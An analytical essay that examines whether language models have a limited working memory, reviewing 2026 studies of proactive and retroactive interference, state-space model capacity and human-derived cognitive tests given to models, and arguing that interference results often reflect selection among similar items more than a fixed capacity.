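Suppose a user tells a coding assistant never to edit a certain file, and three hours later the assistant edits it. If a summary had replaced the earlier conversation and left out the instruction, the model no longer had access to it, so the error isn't evidence about what the model attends to. If the summary is encrypted, the user can't read it to check, but she could ask the model to list its standing instructions.

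### Models whose memory has a fixed size

*State-space models* are a closer parallel to human working memory. They are *recurrent*, which means that they read a text token by token and keep a running summary, or *state*, whose size stays the same however long the text becomes. In simplified form,

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Here xₜ is the current token's vector and hₜ is the state after the model has read it. Aₜ determines how much of the old state remains, and Bₜ determines what the new token adds. If the state were a single number and A were always 0.9, a token's contribution would shrink to about 12 percent of its original size after 20 more tokens. Old information can therefore fade, and new information can overwrite it.

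A fixed size also implies a capacity limit. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ different values, while there are 10ⁿ different lists of n digits. To reproduce any such list, a model needs at least log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits per digit, so 1,000 bits can hold at most 301 digits. *KDA+* (2026) cites a related 2024 result that no state of fixed size can reproduce arbitrary inputs word for word.

In practice, a model can recall far less than the size of its state allows. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) measured how many items small models could recall from sequences of 32 tokens with at least 99 percent accuracy. A transformer recalled ten, the largest number tested. Among the models with a fixed-size state, one using gated linear attention recalled nine, a linear transformer recalled three, and the state-space model Mamba recalled one at each of two state sizes.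 *Naju* (2026) also found that state size alone didn't explain how well models kept or replaced information, because the rules for updating the state mattered too. A low score therefore doesn't show how large a model's memory is, even when that size is fixed.

*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) uses "working memory" in another sense, to mean how much of the context a transformer has to keep available. It proves that on one recall task this amount must grow with the context's length, while a state-space model's state must grow with the number of possible words. A hybrid of the two designs can solve the task with a small model and a small working memory.

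### From a falling curve to a capacity

Wang and Sun's experiment tests *proactive interference*, in which earlier information disrupts memory for later information. The prompt contains a long series of updates to the values of 46 keys. Each key is a category, such as "visual art", and each value is a word from that category. Updates to different keys come in random order, and the model then has to give the latest value of every key.

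As the number of updates per key rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number, so going from 10 updates to 20 lowered accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. The largest models still did fairly well at 400 updates, while all but one of the medium-sized models had fallen to zero accuracy. At first, most errors were earlier values of the same key, but as the updates multiplied, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the prompt.

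Wang and Sun contrast this with two findings about people. They cite Oberauer and Vockenberg (2009) for the claim that human accuracy levels off, so that more outdated information eventually does little further harm. They also cite Festini and Reuter-Lorenz (2014), in which people benefited from instructions to forget earlier material.

Telling models to forget all previous updates to a key helped much less. It improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and the errors clustered on values just before the instruction. A fake exchange worked better. About 120 updates before the end, the researchers inserted a user's question about the current values, made-up answers from the assistant and the start of a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45.

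Wang and Sun conclude that models have a limited working memory capacity, which interference uses up. But the outdated values were still in the context after the fake exchange, and they did much less harm once the text marked them as belonging to a finished task. This is hard to explain if the problem is that the capacity has been used up.

The shape of the curve doesn't require a capacity limit either. Suppose that a model chooses between the latest value and n − 1 outdated ones, and that the latest always has the same advantage, s, in its score. If the model chooses in proportion to the exponentials of the scores, as softmax would, then

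P(latest) = eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

| Values per key | Probability of choosing the latest, with s = 4 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 96% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 50 | 53% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 400 | 12% |

As n rises from 10 to 400, this probability falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of n, even though the model can store and compare any number of values. A model with a larger s would resist interference better because it would distinguish the latest value from the others more clearly, which is a difference in sensitivity rather than capacity.

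The human comparison is also awkward. The model has to report 46 current values however many updates there are. A person with room for about four chunks couldn't do this even if each key had only one value. Wang and Sun take their human results from earlier experiments and don't report giving people the 46-key task.

Better evidence for a capacity claim comes from an experiment that kept the stream of updates the same and varied how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two keys but got less than 5 percent right with all 46. Neither the length of the stream nor the number of outdated values can explain the drop. However, reporting more keys also requires a longer answer, in which early mistakes may make later ones more likely. Researchers could separate tracking from reporting by naming all 46 keys at the start but asking for only one at the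 end, much as Moreland and colleagues used a late cue so that people had to report only one patch.

Wang and Sun also joined several words together to make longer values. With ten words per value, accuracy was below 40 percent for every model, and with forty it was below 5 percent for nearly all of them. They compare this with people's difficulty in remembering longer words, and infer that every kind of load draws on a single resource. But accuracy could fall this much without a shared resource. If an answer counts only when every word is right, and a model gets each word right with independent probability 0.9, it would get 35 percent of the ten-word values and 1.5 percent of the forty-word values right.

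### Earlier and later competitors

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models similar lists but asked for either the first or the latest value of each key. Asking for the first value tests *retroactive interference*, in which later information disrupts memory for earlier information, and asking for the latest value tests the reverse. If a single capacity limited both kinds of recall, models that resisted one kind of interference well should also resist the other.

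With three values per key, average accuracy was about 94 percent for both first and latest values. With 300, it was 25 percent for first values and 3 percent for latest values. Every model did better overall on first values, whereas people in comparable experiments usually suffer more from retroactive interference, in which later items disrupt memory of earlier ones.

Chattaraj and Raj gave each model two scores, each the area under an accuracy curve. The correlation between the scores was 0.21, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.49. A correlation this low is hard to reconcile with a single capacity being the main cause of both scores, though the interval includes moderate correlations.

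The two questions may also require different amounts of searching, which could explain some of the difference in accuracy. As Chattaraj and Raj describe the lists, all 46 first values come together at the beginning, before any updates. The latest values are scattered, and in a long random series one has to go back about 200 pairs on average to find the last value of every key.

Some results don't look like a memory that gradually fills up. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 186.4 for first values but 22.0 for latest values. A model that was perfect with three values per key and always wrong with ten or more would also score 22.0. With 200 or more values per key, accuracy on any given list tended to be either above 85 percent or below 5 percent for the latest values. An average between those figures could mean that a model used a successful procedure on some lists and a different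 one on others.

Chattaraj and Raj suggest that later values partly overwrite the first ones and that larger models have more room to keep them separate, but they acknowledge that they didn't test this explanation inside the models. In a standard transformer, later tokens can't alter what the model has stored for earlier ones, so any interference would have to arise during retrieval.

The two studies also had different results for model size. Wang and Sun sorted 30 open models without extended reasoning into four size classes and found that larger ones resisted proactive interference better. Size class and maximum context length together explained 26 percent of the variance, but context length had no significant effect. Chattaraj and Raj found that the number of parameters explained 49 percent of the variance in resistance to retroactive interference but only 6 percent for proactive interference,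 which was not statistically significant.

They attribute the disagreement partly to their larger share of *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the total parameter count overstates their effective size. Their size estimates for proprietary models are another likely source of error. They assign 2.5 trillion parameters to each of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, although on latest values the nano model scored 21.0 and the other two scored 99.2 and 109.1. If the nano model is much smaller, as its name suggests, using the same estimate for all three hides an effect of size.

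Meta has published the sizes of its Llama models. These are Chattaraj and Raj's scores for the text-only models in the 3.1 and 3.2 series:

| Parameters | Score for first values | Score for latest values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 126.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 billion | 113.6 | 16.8 |
| 8 billion | 128.3 | 57.1 |
| 70 billion | 134.6 | 87.1 |
| 405 billion | 141.7 | 57.2 |

Resistance to proactive interference rises steeply up to 70 billion parameters and then falls. Five models from one company are too limited a sample to be conclusive, but they fit Wang and Sun's finding better than one would expect from the 6 percent figure. The two overall estimates are also compatible. An R² of 0.06 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24, and with 39 models the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.52. Wang and Sun's 26 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.51, which is just inside that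 interval.

### Human tests given to models

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, adapted 13 psychological tests for 54 open models with up to 141 billion parameters and compared the results with published human data. They warn that the digit-span scores aren't estimates of capacity, because the digits stay visible to the model. Models repeated 75 percent of nine-digit lists correctly, compared with 33 percent for people. But they reversed only 61 percent of three-digit lists, compared with 96 percent for people. A difference in memory size can't explain both results.

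Another test presents a list of 16 words five times and asks the subject to recall as many as possible after each presentation. People recalled 7.2 words the first time and gained about 1.5 with each repetition. Models recalled 13.5 the first time and then got slightly worse. The test measures learning in people, but the models had the written list in their context and could copy from it.

The two working memory tests, digit span and N-back, also showed little sign of measuring the same thing in models. Their scores correlated at only 0.08 among models, compared with 0.32 among people. The models' scores were very reliable, so noise doesn't explain the low correlation. Hou and colleagues also tried to predict each model's score on one test from its scores on others in the same psychological group, after allowing for a general factor closely tied to model size. Using these groups reduced the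 prediction error by 3 percent, but about 15 percent of random groupings did at least as well. In 97 of 100 simulations where the grouping was about as strong as it is in people, no more than 5 percent of random groupings did at least as well as the psychological one.

Psychologists' labels for these tests are therefore a poor guide to which model scores correlate. Hou and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that models lack the abilities the labels name, because the result covers only 13 tests adapted to text.

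Wang and colleagues tried to make models forget as people do. In their system, a model read the material, saved notes in at most four entries and answered from the notes alone. This brought scores much closer to human ones, especially in digit span, where people averaged 6.88 digits and unrestricted models recalled all 20. But after getting one digit wrong, people also got the next one wrong 71 percent of the time, while the restricted models did so 94 percent of the time, often because they had left off the end of the list. Matching an average human score is therefore weak evidence that a model forgets in the same way. Each entry could also hold a free-form summary, so four entries may not be equivalent to four human chunks.

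### Written reasoning as notes

People get around the limits of working memory by writing things down, and a model can do something similar by writing out its reasoning. When a model tracks a ball under a series of cups, it can record the ball's position after every swap, so it needs only the latest position and the next swap to continue. A person could also repeat fifty digits in a memory test if they wrote them down.

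A person's notes are outside her working memory, and she has to reread them to use them, but a model's written reasoning goes into the same context as the prompt and competes for attention weight in the same way. Reasoning that contains many outdated values could add to the interference.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Wang and Sun compared four models with versions trained to reason at length, and in three cases the reasoning version did no better. They could test these versions only up to about 100 updates because the reasoning ran into output limits. In Chattaraj and Raj's study, reasoning models scored 18 percent higher than the others on first values but did poorly on latest values. In Hou and colleagues' study, only the three models that reasoned at length beat people at telling N-back targets from lures.

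Anthropic explains that its software removes Claude's reasoning from previous turns, except while Claude is still working with the results of a tool. If Claude works out a value in its reasoning but leaves it out of its reply, it may have to work out the value again in the next turn.

Files are more like a person's notebook than like working memory. Anthropic describes Claude playing a Pokémon game and keeping notes, such as a count of the steps it has spent training its Pokémon, that remain available after the software clears the context. Success at the game depends on the model, its notes and the software that reloads them. A behavioural test can't separate their contributions unless it varies each one.

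### Interference among similar items

The comparison with human working memory is strongest for competition among similar items. People and models both mistake N-back lures for matches more often than they do other non-matches, and both can give an outdated value instead of the current one. When Gong removed half of the distractors' letter information, false alarms fell from about 20–30 percent to about 10 percent, while the rate of correct "match" answers barely changed. Gong considers this consistent with theories that attribute the limits of human working memory to interference.

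Such competition doesn't require a small or fading memory. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) trained models to recall what had followed a given symbol. When a symbol had several successors, standard transformers and a model with a fixed-size state both spread their predictions over the alternatives. A transformer that attends only to the latest exact match predicted the most recent successor. The standard transformer still had every symbol and its successor in its context, so the competition came from how it selected among them. Spreading predictions wasn't necessarily a mistake, because nothing in the training had established which successor was right.

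The resemblance doesn't extend to the details, since people usually have more trouble with later competing items and models with earlier ones. Models also differ widely from one another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170.3 out of 188 for latest values in Chattaraj and Raj's experiment, and the newer GPT-6 Astra was almost perfect at picking out one of eight similar requests in very long conversations. These results count against Wang and Sun's suggestion that limited resistance to interference is inherent in transformers.

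Replacing outdated values with unrelated text of the same length should improve the answers if interference between similar items causes the errors, but should make little difference if every token uses up the same budget. Yinuo Liu compared competing statements with neutral text, and the results favour interference, but partly because nothing marked which of the rival codes was right. Wang and Sun's lists would avoid that problem, since the instructions ask for the latest value.
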